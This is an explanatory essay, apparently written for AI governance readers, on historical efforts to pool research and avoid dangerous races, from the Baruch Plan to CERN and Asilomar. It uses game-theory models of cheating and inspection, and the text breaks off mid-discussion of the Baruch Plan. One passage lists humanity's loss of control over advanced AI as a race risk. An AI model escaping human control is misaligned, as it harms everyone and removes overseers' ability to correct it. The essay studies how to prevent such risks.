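# Historical attempts to pool research and avoid a dangerous race, and why they held or failed

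## What pooling research is meant to prevent, and how to judge whether it worked

Since the 1940s, scientists and governments have tried several times to cooperate on a powerful technology instead of competing for it. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage the most dangerous parts of atomic energy. This proposal became known as the Baruch Plan, after Bernard Baruch, the envoy who presented it. In 1954 twelve European states founded CERN, a shared laboratory for nuclear and particle physics near Geneva. Molecular biologists agreed in 1974 to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms), and met the next year at Asilomar in California to decide how to proceed. From 1990 publicly funded laboratories in several countries divided the work of reading the human genome, and later began publishing the sequence as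 they read it.

Writers on artificial intelligence now often cite this history, and for opposite purposes. Darryl Wright, in a student project for a 2023 course on AI governance, observed that calls for a "CERN for AI" can leave unclear whether the aim is safer systems or more capable ones. Other people want a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent people at most mental work. The original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pooled the work of allies in order to beat an enemy. To learn much from such precedents, readers need to know what danger the participants faced, what they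 agreed to do about it, and what success would have looked like.

### When a race is dangerous

A dangerous race is a contest in which the wish to be first leads rivals to accept risks that fall on everyone. It requires two conditions. Going faster must make the work less safe, so that a rival who takes more care falls behind, and the harm must reach people other than the one who took the risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) builds its formal model on both conditions. Each state chooses how much performance to give up for safety, and a disaster hurts winner and loser alike. The abstract of *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on how rivals might avoid such races, describes the same structure as "private benefits and broadly distributed risks".

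The first atomic bomb is the standard example. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and that he privately urged the American government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, though some worry lasted until after the first test in July 1945. The Americans pressed on partly because nobody in Washington knew how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

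The German programme did not in fact progress far, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to govern atomic energy. A race can therefore be dangerous even when one side is making little progress, because the danger depends on what each side believes about the other. Talk of a race thus deserves some suspicion too. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the risks of the race narrative in AI as well as those of an actual race.

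Some experimental evidence supports blaming the race itself, and not only reckless people, for unsafe development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Their choices depended on what the opponent had done before and on who was ahead, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. An idealised game is very different from decision-making in a defence ministry, but the result suggests that someone who is careful when ahead may become careless after falling behind.

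Most races are not dangerous in this sense. Scientists race for priority, the credit for publishing first, and this can lower the quality of their work without endangering anybody. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) examined the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures with objective quality measures for each entry. Proteins with more scientific promise attracted more competition, and scientists determined their structures faster and less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them care less about publication and priority, which is evidence that competition caused it. Hill and Stein put the cost of improving the poor structures at between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since the archive opened in 1971. That damage is expensive but repairable, unlike the damage from an ignited atmosphere or an escaped pathogen.

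The usual complaint about a race for profit, such as a race for a patent, is waste, since several firms pay for much the same research and only one gets the patent. Countries also race for prestige. In May 1961, according to the NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA and Defense Department officials recommended a manned Moon landing, however small its military or scientific value, as the best way to get ahead of the Soviet Union and win back lost prestige. Astronauts ran grave risks, and three died in a launch pad fire in 1967, but those risks did not extend to the rest of the world.

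But motive alone does not determine whether a race is dangerous. A firm that rushes an unsafe microbe to market for profit is in a dangerous race if the microbe can spread, while two navies that each add another battleship may not be. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish races for a new technology from build-ups of existing weapons, where the main risks are war and wasted money. Glaser uses "dangerous" in another sense in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, where he asks whether arming was the best way for a state to protect itself.

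Rendall and colleagues list three dangers in a race for advanced AI, which differ in whom they would harm. Losing the race would harm the state that was overtaken and benefit its rival. War would harm many more people. An atomic arms race therefore fits the definition of a dangerous race, because to avoid falling behind, each side accepts a higher chance of a war that would spread beyond its own borders. Loss of human control over AI would harm everyone, including whoever won the race.

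### Four forms of cooperation

People use "cooperation" for arrangements that require very different things of their members. The broadest distinction is between doing research together and restraining what each party does alone. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) similarly divide the possible jobs of an international AI body into research, development and diffusion on one side and rule-making and enforcement on the other. Four forms of cooperation recur in the history, each with its own drawbacks.

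A pooled project is joint research in which rivals or allies put money, people or results into one programme. Members give up part of their budgets, some of their best staff for a time, sole ownership of what the programme finds, and some say over its direction. They keep everything else, which can include a national programme in the same field. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) recommends merging teams to make a race safer, because in most situations teams skimp less on precautions when there are fewer of them and they are less hostile to each other. The reasoning about numbers applies only if the original teams disappear. If two states open a joint laboratory and keep their own, there are three teams instead of two.

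A moratorium is an agreed, temporary halt to a stated class of experiments. Members stop those experiments and may lose a lead over slower rivals, but they don't pool their research. They can keep their results private, continue related work, and prepare for the end of the halt. A moratorium's effect therefore depends heavily on how members choose which experiments to stop and who decides when the halt ends.

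In the 1940s, "international control" meant placing atomic materials and facilities under an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe define the term somewhat more broadly, to include regulation by treaty, and summarise seven plans from 1944 to 1946. Supporters of control wanted to keep the benefits of atomic energy, which a simple ban would have thrown away along with the bombs. Governments would give up more under international control than under any other form on this list. In the stronger versions, a state would lose its independent authority over mines, plants and stocks of material, its right to make the weapon, and much of its secrecy, because the international body would have to see what it was doing. It would keep the peaceful uses that the body allowed.

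Open release means publishing results at once so that nobody can own them exclusively. Researchers who practise it give up their head start and any patent or licence fee that secrecy would have protected, but they still choose their own questions, run their own laboratories and compete for credit. Anyone can use the results without joining a group or promising anything. This is useful when the fear is that one company will own a body of knowledge, but it is a problem when the results could help someone build a weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that when gene sequences for Ebola, influenza and other deadly pathogens appeared on the Internet, at a time when terrorist groups were multiplying, attention turned towards preventing their spread.

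Real arrangements mix these forms. A pooled project can adopt open release as its rule for publication, and a moratorium can be replaced by permanent regulation. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the competitor who is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange.

### Three tests

One test of a pooling arrangement is whether it began, meaning that the parties whose race was at issue accepted its terms and started to act on them. A plan that only one government has adopted as policy doesn't meet this test, however serious its drafters were, and that government's enthusiasm is weak evidence that the plan will go further. Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical schemes for controlling a dangerous technology can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

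An arrangement held under competitive pressure if its members kept its terms while they had a reason to break them. Lasting a long time doesn't prove this, because an arrangement that nobody wanted to break will last too. The evidence has to include a moment when a member could have benefited from defection, which means breaking the terms, openly or in secret, to gain a lead. For example, a member may have made a discovery worth keeping back or seen a rival closing in. If there was no such moment, nobody knows whether the arrangement would have held. Secret defection makes this harder to judge, because a broken agreement can look sound until the archives open.

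To count as having prevented a race, a pooling agreement must have led the rivals to take fewer shared risks for the sake of being first than they would otherwise have taken. The evidence for this is always indirect, because it requires a comparison with a history that never happened. The test also covers work that the agreement left alone and capable actors who never joined. It does not apply where no dangerous race existed or threatened, though the cooperation may still have been worthwhile because it paid for an instrument that no single country could afford or sped up the science.

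A pooling arrangement can hold perfectly and still fail to prevent the harm it was meant to prevent. Suppose two rival states, North and South, both want to engineer a microbe that turns farm waste into fuel. A badly tested strain could escape and ruin crops on every continent. The two governments open a joint laboratory. Each pays half the cost, sends a hundred scientists and promises to share every result. In the sixth year, the scientists from North find an enzyme worth a fortune. Their ministry would like to take it home and patent it, but hands over the data within the week. Two years later, South does the same with a finding that interests its army. Each state could have gained by defecting and neither did, so the arrangement held.

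Meanwhile each state has five hundred scientists working on the same microbe in a national programme, which the agreement permits. Neither government knows how far the other has got. North, afraid of coming second, cuts its containment trials from two years to six months. South hears a rumour of this and drops its trials altogether. The two states are now in a dangerous race, though neither has broken the agreement. The joint laboratory may even have sped up the race, since both national programmes use its results and hire the people it trained. To stop the race, North and South would have to limit or close their national programmes and let somebody check that they had done so. A government that gladly pays half the cost of a joint laboratory might well refuse to do that.

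An agreement can also make the world safer even if it is broken. Suppose the two states had agreed to halt field releases for two years, and South had broken the agreement after one. If both had finished their containment trials during that year, the world would still have been safer.

### The cases

| Case | Date | Participants | Form of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime atomic bomb project | 1941–1945 | United States, with Britain and Canada as junior partners | Pooled project among allies |
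| Baruch Plan | 1946 | Proposed by the United States at the United Nations, with the Soviet Union as the essential partner | International control (proposal) |
| CERN | Founded 1954 | Twelve European states at the start | Pooled project |
| Intelsat (communications satellites) | Founded 1964 | United States and mostly Western partners at first, later more than 100 states | Pooled project with joint ownership |
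| Asilomar moratorium | 1974–1975 | Molecular biologists in the United States and abroad | Moratorium |
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | Public and charitable funders and laboratories in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China | Pooled project with open release |
| ITER (experimental fusion reactor) | Agreement signed 2006 | China, European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, United States | Pooled project |

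The four most cited precedents, the Baruch Plan, CERN, the Human Genome Project and Asilomar, differ in kind. The Baruch Plan was a proposal to take atomic energy out of national control. CERN is a laboratory. People remember the Human Genome Project above all for giving its data away, and Asilomar for a pause that scientists called on their own work. Success in one kind is weak evidence about the prospects of another. For example, states that share the cost of a particle accelerator have not shown that they would give up a uranium plant. Ho and colleagues make a similar distinction. They compare CERN and ITER to a possible project for AI safety research, but group the Atomic Development Authority, the body proposed after the war to run atomic energy, with organisations that hold dangerous technologies.

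Not all four efforts faced a dangerous race. The Baruch Plan did, since it was meant to prevent an atomic arms race. CERN did not, because its remit, which Wright quotes, is "nuclear research of a pure scientific and fundamental character", and finding a particle first puts nobody at risk. The Human Genome Project raced the company Celera, but the stakes were credit and ownership. Asilomar is harder to classify. The biologists competed for priority, and some of them feared that an altered organism might escape and spread disease, a danger they would all have shared. In 1974 nobody knew how large that danger was, or whether it existed.

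## Why rivals would pool, and why they would cheat

North and South, the two invented states whose joint laboratory failed to stop their race, had good reasons both to pool their work and to cheat. These reasons are easier to see with a few numbers, which are also invented.

Suppose a new technology is worth 100 to the state that gets it first and nothing to the other, and that a disaster would leave both with nothing. If both states race, there is a 40% chance of disaster, and otherwise each is equally likely to win, so each expects 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30. If they pool the work and split the value equally, they can take more care, which reduces the chance of disaster to 10%, and each expects 0.9 × 50 = 45.

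Suppose North stays in the pool but secretly runs its own programme on the shared results. It has a 90% chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is 30%, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 = 63. South, which keeps to the agreement, has an expected payoff of 7. In the table, North's expected payoff comes first in each cell.

| | South keeps the terms | South races |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps the terms | 45, 45 | 7, 63 |
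| North races | 63, 7 | 30, 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. North and South each get more by racing, whatever the other does, so they end up with 30 each when they could have had 45.

Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, early enough that both states go back to racing, cheating is worth 30*p* + 63(1 − *p*). This falls below 45 only when *p* exceeds 18/33, or about 55%. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they miss up to about 45% of it, but only if they catch it before North has won.

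Pooling can hold without inspectors. If a secret programme would win only 60% of the time, cheating yields 0.7 × 0.6 × 100 = 42, so neither state gains by cheating on a partner that pools. But the victim of cheating would expect 28, compared with 30 from racing, so a state that expects its partner to cheat would still rather race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because pooling depends on the two states trusting each other at the start.

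Much of the argument about whether to race is therefore an argument about payoffs. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say the case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma, and they reject that assumption. They argue that racing raises several risks, that its advocates may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that it makes opponents more likely to race too. In the example above, cheating is no longer worthwhile once it carries more than a 50% chance of disaster. Two governments could agree about each other's intentions and still disagree about whether to pool because one thinks the technology is more dangerous.

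### How much safety a racer gives up

The example takes the chances of disaster as fixed, but in a real race they depend on how careful the competitors choose to be. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, models that choice. Each of *n* teams has some capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

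They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains the team *se*ε/μ. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*), and if that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity, and it rises with μ because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

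The table below applies their formulas to the case where μ is 2.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, disaster can be more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. A leader who can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take more risks, but a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. Adding teams generally makes disaster more likely, but with private information and a high μ it makes disaster less likely, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that took care. When enmity and μ are both low, public information can be safer than private information.

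The discouraging result about information assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, so when two teams are level, the smallest cut in safety decides the race. The race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, introduced in the first section, allows for luck. A state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead in performance, at a rate they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. Under most conditions, races become more dangerous as decisiveness rises. Public information about capabilities is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

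Emery-Xu and colleagues' best historical illustration is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans hurried to catch up. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Khrushchev had perhaps hoped that a large gap would discourage his rival, but a gap that nobody could check had the opposite effect. The example is only suggestive, because Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one case for each combination of gap and information, which can illustrate a model but not test it. Much of the missile race was also a build-up of existing weapons rather than a race for a new technology.

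A critic could also change the assumptions about who causes the disaster and who suffers it. In the basic version of both models, only the winner's carelessness matters. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests add to the danger as well, both states took fewer precautions, because each state's own care now removed only part of the danger it faced. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead puts the risk on the player who skips precautions, which partly deters recklessness. The laboratory experiment described earlier, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, also used private risk. Its participants risked their own winnings, so it is better evidence that people take chances when they fall behind than that they would impose those chances on everybody else.

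The gap between rivals also matters, and its effect depends on how hostile they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) argues that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* adds that when the rewards of being ahead are high, its bargain between leader and laggard can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

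### Restraint without a treaty

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't react to each other, whereas real rivals watch each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from a standstill to a maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than that maximum. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk doesn't fall as the leader pulls further away.

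When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level can't sustain restraint in equilibrium. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can limit development to the pace of safety research without a contract. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, as in the assurance game, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint works because a firm that abandons it endangers its own profits and prompts its rival to race to catch up. Faster safety research helps, but a race remains possible even when that research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop.

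This result depends on each firm being able to see the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. The longer a firm can hide them, the bigger the lead it can build by cheating before its rival responds, and the harder restraint becomes. The model also assumes that both firms know how large the risk is. In practice, rivals may disagree about the risk, and a firm that thinks it is small has less reason to wait. A third firm that ignored the arrangement would be another problem.

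### Inspection that also helps an enemy

In the example of North and South, a 55% chance of detection was enough to make pooling hold, so it seems odd that states don't let in enough inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain this with the transparency-security trade-off: inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack or theft. They argue that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why states so seldom agree to limit weapons, because a state can remove the fear by opening its territory.

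In their model one state might arm in secret and another watches it. A deal deters the first state from arming if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the watching state notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is also the most the watching state can offer to reward compliance. *W* is what the arming state could get in a conflict with its new weapons, *V* is what it would get if the deal collapsed, *k* is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from exposure, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

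There is also a maximum level of inspection that a state can safely accept, because inspectors who learn whether a base holds forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. If inspection reveals too much, the inspecting state gains more by using what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The other state foresees this and refuses inspection. A deal that depends on inspection is possible only if the minimum level needed is below this maximum. Suppose North can safely tolerate inspection only up to a 40% chance of detection, but South needs 55%. No level would satisfy both, even though both would gain from pooling.

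If inspection revealed nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would gain no more than it could have gained without a deal, and the other state would respond just as fast. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that similar results hold when both sides can arm.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. To be sure that the programmes were over, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, an agency that both hid weapons work and guarded him. The same access could have helped his enemies kill him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams at a time when the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him.

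Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in the open and which spies could count. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how weak its forces were. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it couldn't accept the same inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

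These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said about it, and some officials had other reasons to object to inspectors. The argument also treats each government as a single actor that will take any deal that leaves it better off, and a critic would object that this leaves out domestic politics. Their own account of the 1987 treaty partly supports that objection, since Soviet leaders changed their minds partly after deciding that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block a deal only because the trade-off rules out the inspections that would satisfy them. They also note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

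In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues argue that teams are safer when they know less about how capable their rivals are. This is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's case for inspection, which is about knowing whether a rival is keeping its promises. Unfortunately, an inspector who learns whether a rival is keeping its promises will often also learn how capable it is.

Technologies with civilian uses make this worse, because inspectors must look more closely to tell a forbidden activity from a permitted one. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has civilian uses to some degree. Coe and Vaynman suggest using satellites and other sensors to do some of the monitoring from outside, and note that open societies are easier to monitor. They also suggest that a neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state was complying, if both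 sides trusted it to be impartial and to keep out spies.

A more drastic remedy is to put the technology under one owner. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare four ways of governing a powerful military technology: stopping its spread while agreeing on norms for its use, monitoring every state's work, giving one international body a monopoly, and letting whoever gets ahead dominate. They found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of such a technology when it had no ready substitute. Intrusive inspections for nuclear energy apply mostly to regional powers.

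They argue that an international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring but might reduce national sovereignty. One likely reason it would need less monitoring is that if all legitimate work happens in one place, inspectors who find such work elsewhere don't have to determine its purpose. This advantage holds only if secret work is hard to hide and every state trusts whoever runs the monopoly. The argument from precedent is weaker than it seems, because few technologies qualify as precedents and much depends on what counts as a substitute.

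### What to look for in the history

In the models, whether rivals pool depends partly on beliefs that a treaty's text may leave out. One is how much the participants thought a lead was worth. Pooling should be easiest when success looks distant or several parties can profit from it, and hardest when a government thinks one more push will win the race. Another is whether the decision-makers, and not only their scientists, believed that a disaster would hurt them even if they won.

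How quickly a member could cheat matters as much as the chance of catching it. A secret plant that takes five years to build gives the other members time to respond, while a secret experiment in an ordinary laboratory may give them none. It also matters what else inspectors would see on the way to the plant, a problem that arose in the 1946 negotiations over atomic energy. Every capable outsider is another competitor, even if all the members comply.

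Some cases could also count against the models. If members had a strong temptation to cheat, little chance of being caught and no great fear of disaster, but kept to the agreement anyway, then they had a reason to comply that the models' payoffs leave out. That reason might be loyalty to an ally or a scientist's reputation among colleagues.

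## International ownership of atomic energy: the Baruch Plan

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He argued to both that the United States should tell the Soviet Union about its atomic bomb project and start negotiating over international control. Bohr expected an arms race after the war and saw no other way to avoid one. In a memorandum for Roosevelt he called for a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security". As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, he gave no details. He did not explain who would check that governments kept their promises, or what would happen to the plants and bombs that existed by then.

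Some American officials had similar ideas. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the country's wartime science, warned the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing scientific knowledge with everyone, keeping manufacturing and military details secret, and having an international organisation carry out inspections. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, Bush proposed a more detailed plan, which would begin with a United Nations agency circulating scientific information. Inspectors would then start work while governments gradually exchanged information about their materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Bush had begun to deal with staging, the order in which members disclose, hand over or give up what they have, which became the hardest part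 of the problem.

Secretary of State James Byrnes had taken a harder line, but he adopted a version of Bush's plan after finding that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviet Union. He took it to Moscow in December 1945, where Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Soviet side had obtained the important condition that the commission would answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

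### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The United States now needed a proposal. Byrnes gave the job to a committee led by his under secretary, Dean Acheson, and the committee asked five consultants to work out the technical side. David Lilienthal led the consultants. He ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. After seven weeks of almost continuous work, they published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

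The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, a scheme in which nations would promise not to build bombs, keep their own atomic industries and admit inspectors. Most of the steps in making a bomb are also steps in producing atomic power, so an inspector at a reactor would have to judge what its owners meant to do with the plutonium. Guarding a single uranium separation plant against theft would take about 300 inspectors. They would have to check people of every rank as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists and probably students were working. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anybody else would.

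The consultants also doubted that inspectors could do the job well. The technology was changing quickly, and inspectors who did no research would not recognise a plant that worked on an unfamiliar principle. Able scientists would not want police work with no prospect of discovery, which, the consultants wrote, might attract the kind of man who had once joined the prohibition squads. Worst of all, inspection would leave the rivalry between nations in place. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme, and hundreds of foreigners questioning its citizens would keep that suspicion alive.

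The consultants believed that inspection alone would fail even if nobody used it for spying. These objections are therefore separate from the trade-off between transparency and security, in which inspection exposes a state to attack.

### What the Atomic Development Authority would do

The consultants proposed instead to take the dangerous work away from nations and give it to a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owners said the ore was for, so inspectors would no longer need to guess at motives. The consultants called such a violation a "red light". They did not think a government could hide every step from mine to bomb, even if it could hide some.

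The Authority's control would begin with raw materials. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium can supply explosive material once there is enough uranium to start with. The Authority would survey the world for both, own or lease the deposits, and run the mines and refineries. Its geologists would need the right to enter any region. The consultants thought this was manageable because rich ores seemed to occur only under special geological conditions. This was a weak point because, as Wu notes, prospectors later found uranium where nobody in 1946 had expected it.

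The Authority would also own every plant that could make the explosive material for a bomb. It would take over the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and build others. National governments and private companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and research, and could run small research reactors and some power reactors under licence. But only the dangerous plants could make the fuel for those power reactors, and they would generate about as much power as the reactors did. The consultants therefore expected about half of all atomic power to be an international monopoly.

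The plan made pooled research part of a system of international control. The Authority would have its own research centres, and it alone would study atomic explosives. The consultants reasoned that the Authority had to know more than any possible cheat, and that it had to keep redrawing the line between safe and dangerous work as the science changed. Research would also attract good staff, who could do much of the necessary inspecting during visits to advise on reactor design.

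Much of the freedom the plan left to nations depended on "denatured" fuel. The Authority would denature uranium or plutonium by mixing the explosive form with another form of the same element, which chemists cannot separate out by ordinary means. The mixture was supposed to run a reactor but not make a bomb. The consultants warned that a country with enough engineering skill could undo the process, but newspaper readers unfamiliar with denaturing could easily take it for a guarantee. Within weeks, twelve scientists from the wartime project, including Oppenheimer, tried to correct that impression in a Department of State press release that shares the report's popular name, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They estimated that a country would need between one and three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If the country might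 already have such a plant, they thought it unwise to count on even one year.

Later assessments of denaturing are harsher. Zaidi and Dafoe state that the kind the plan assumed is not technically possible, and Wu found in 1972 that nobody had demonstrated it in 25 years. The consultants had relied on denaturing to keep both the monopoly and the inspectorate small. Without it, the Authority would have had to own all the power reactors as well, or monitor them with the large number of inspectors that the consultants had wanted to avoid.

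The consultants also planned for failure. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed or a government seized the plants on its own soil. A seizure would give the other countries clear warning, and they would have plants of their own to use. The United States, which had the world's only such plants in 1946, would have to let an international body build them elsewhere, perhaps in the Soviet Union. The consultants acknowledged in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the plan would speed up the loss of an American monopoly that would end anyway, and that nearly all of the country's advantages would be gone once the plan was in full operation.

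### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing. In return, Baruch gave a written assurance that there would be no disclosures without safeguards. He didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he filled his delegation with bankers and a mining engineer. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to continue under him, partly to stay free to criticise him. Baruch addressed the new United Nations commission on 14 June 1946.

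Baruch kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger role. His mining engineer thought international ownership of mines would be difficult, and mining executives had told Baruch that it would upset wages and be impossible to manage. He therefore proposed giving the Authority "dominion" over raw materials, a vaguer term than ownership. Companies could go on mining and refining under its supervision. This weakened the consultants' best idea, because an inspector who found a private mine could no longer treat it as a violation in itself and would have to find out what was happening to the ore.

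Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The consultants had designed a system to warn of violations but had said little about how to respond to them. Baruch added a call for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which could include atomic attack, and proposed that no member of the Security Council be able to veto it.

The veto became the most public dispute of the negotiations, although several Americans thought the dispute pointless. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann observed that a serious violation would break up cooperation in the United Nations anyway. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war, whatever the Security Council's rules. Baruch was right that the consultants' plan lacked a way to punish violators, but a vote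 could not provide one, because punishing a great power would require a war, and governments would decide on war for themselves.

The veto had more practical value for the Soviet Union. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and a Soviet physicist who advised his country's delegation expected that any controlling body would in practice be American. With the veto, the Soviet Union could stop such a body from acting against its interests in matters well short of war. Baruch was therefore asking for a concession that would gain the United States little and that the Soviet Union had special reason to refuse. He had also stressed it so much in public that he could hardly back down.

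### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that began with disarmament and kept the veto. Governments would sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and within three months they would destroy any they had. Each country would pass its own laws to punish violators. One committee would then arrange the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to ensure compliance.

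Only the United States had bombs to destroy, and it would have had to destroy them before anyone had worked out a system of verification. Historians believe the Soviet leaders did not expect their proposal to be accepted, and wanted its propaganda value and whatever they could learn about the American programme. In July Gromyko told the commission that his government could not accept the American proposals as they stood, either in whole or in part. He said the proposed inspections were incompatible with state sovereignty.

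### Who would have gone first

Acheson's committee had discussed the order of events (see table) in its covering letter to the consultants' report. It left many details for later, including when the United States would stop making bombs.

| Step | What the United States would reveal or give up | What the Soviet Union would reveal or give up |
|---|---|---|
| Governments negotiate | Enough theory to judge whether the plan could work | Nothing specified |
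| The Authority starts work, beginning with raw materials | Most of its remaining scientific knowledge, and its uranium and thorium | The whereabouts of its uranium and thorium, control over them, and entry for foreign geologists |
| The Authority takes over production | Industrial know-how, Oak Ridge and Hanford | Any plants of its own |
| The Authority takes over research on explosives | The design of the bomb and, at a date still to be decided, its bombs | Its own weapons research |

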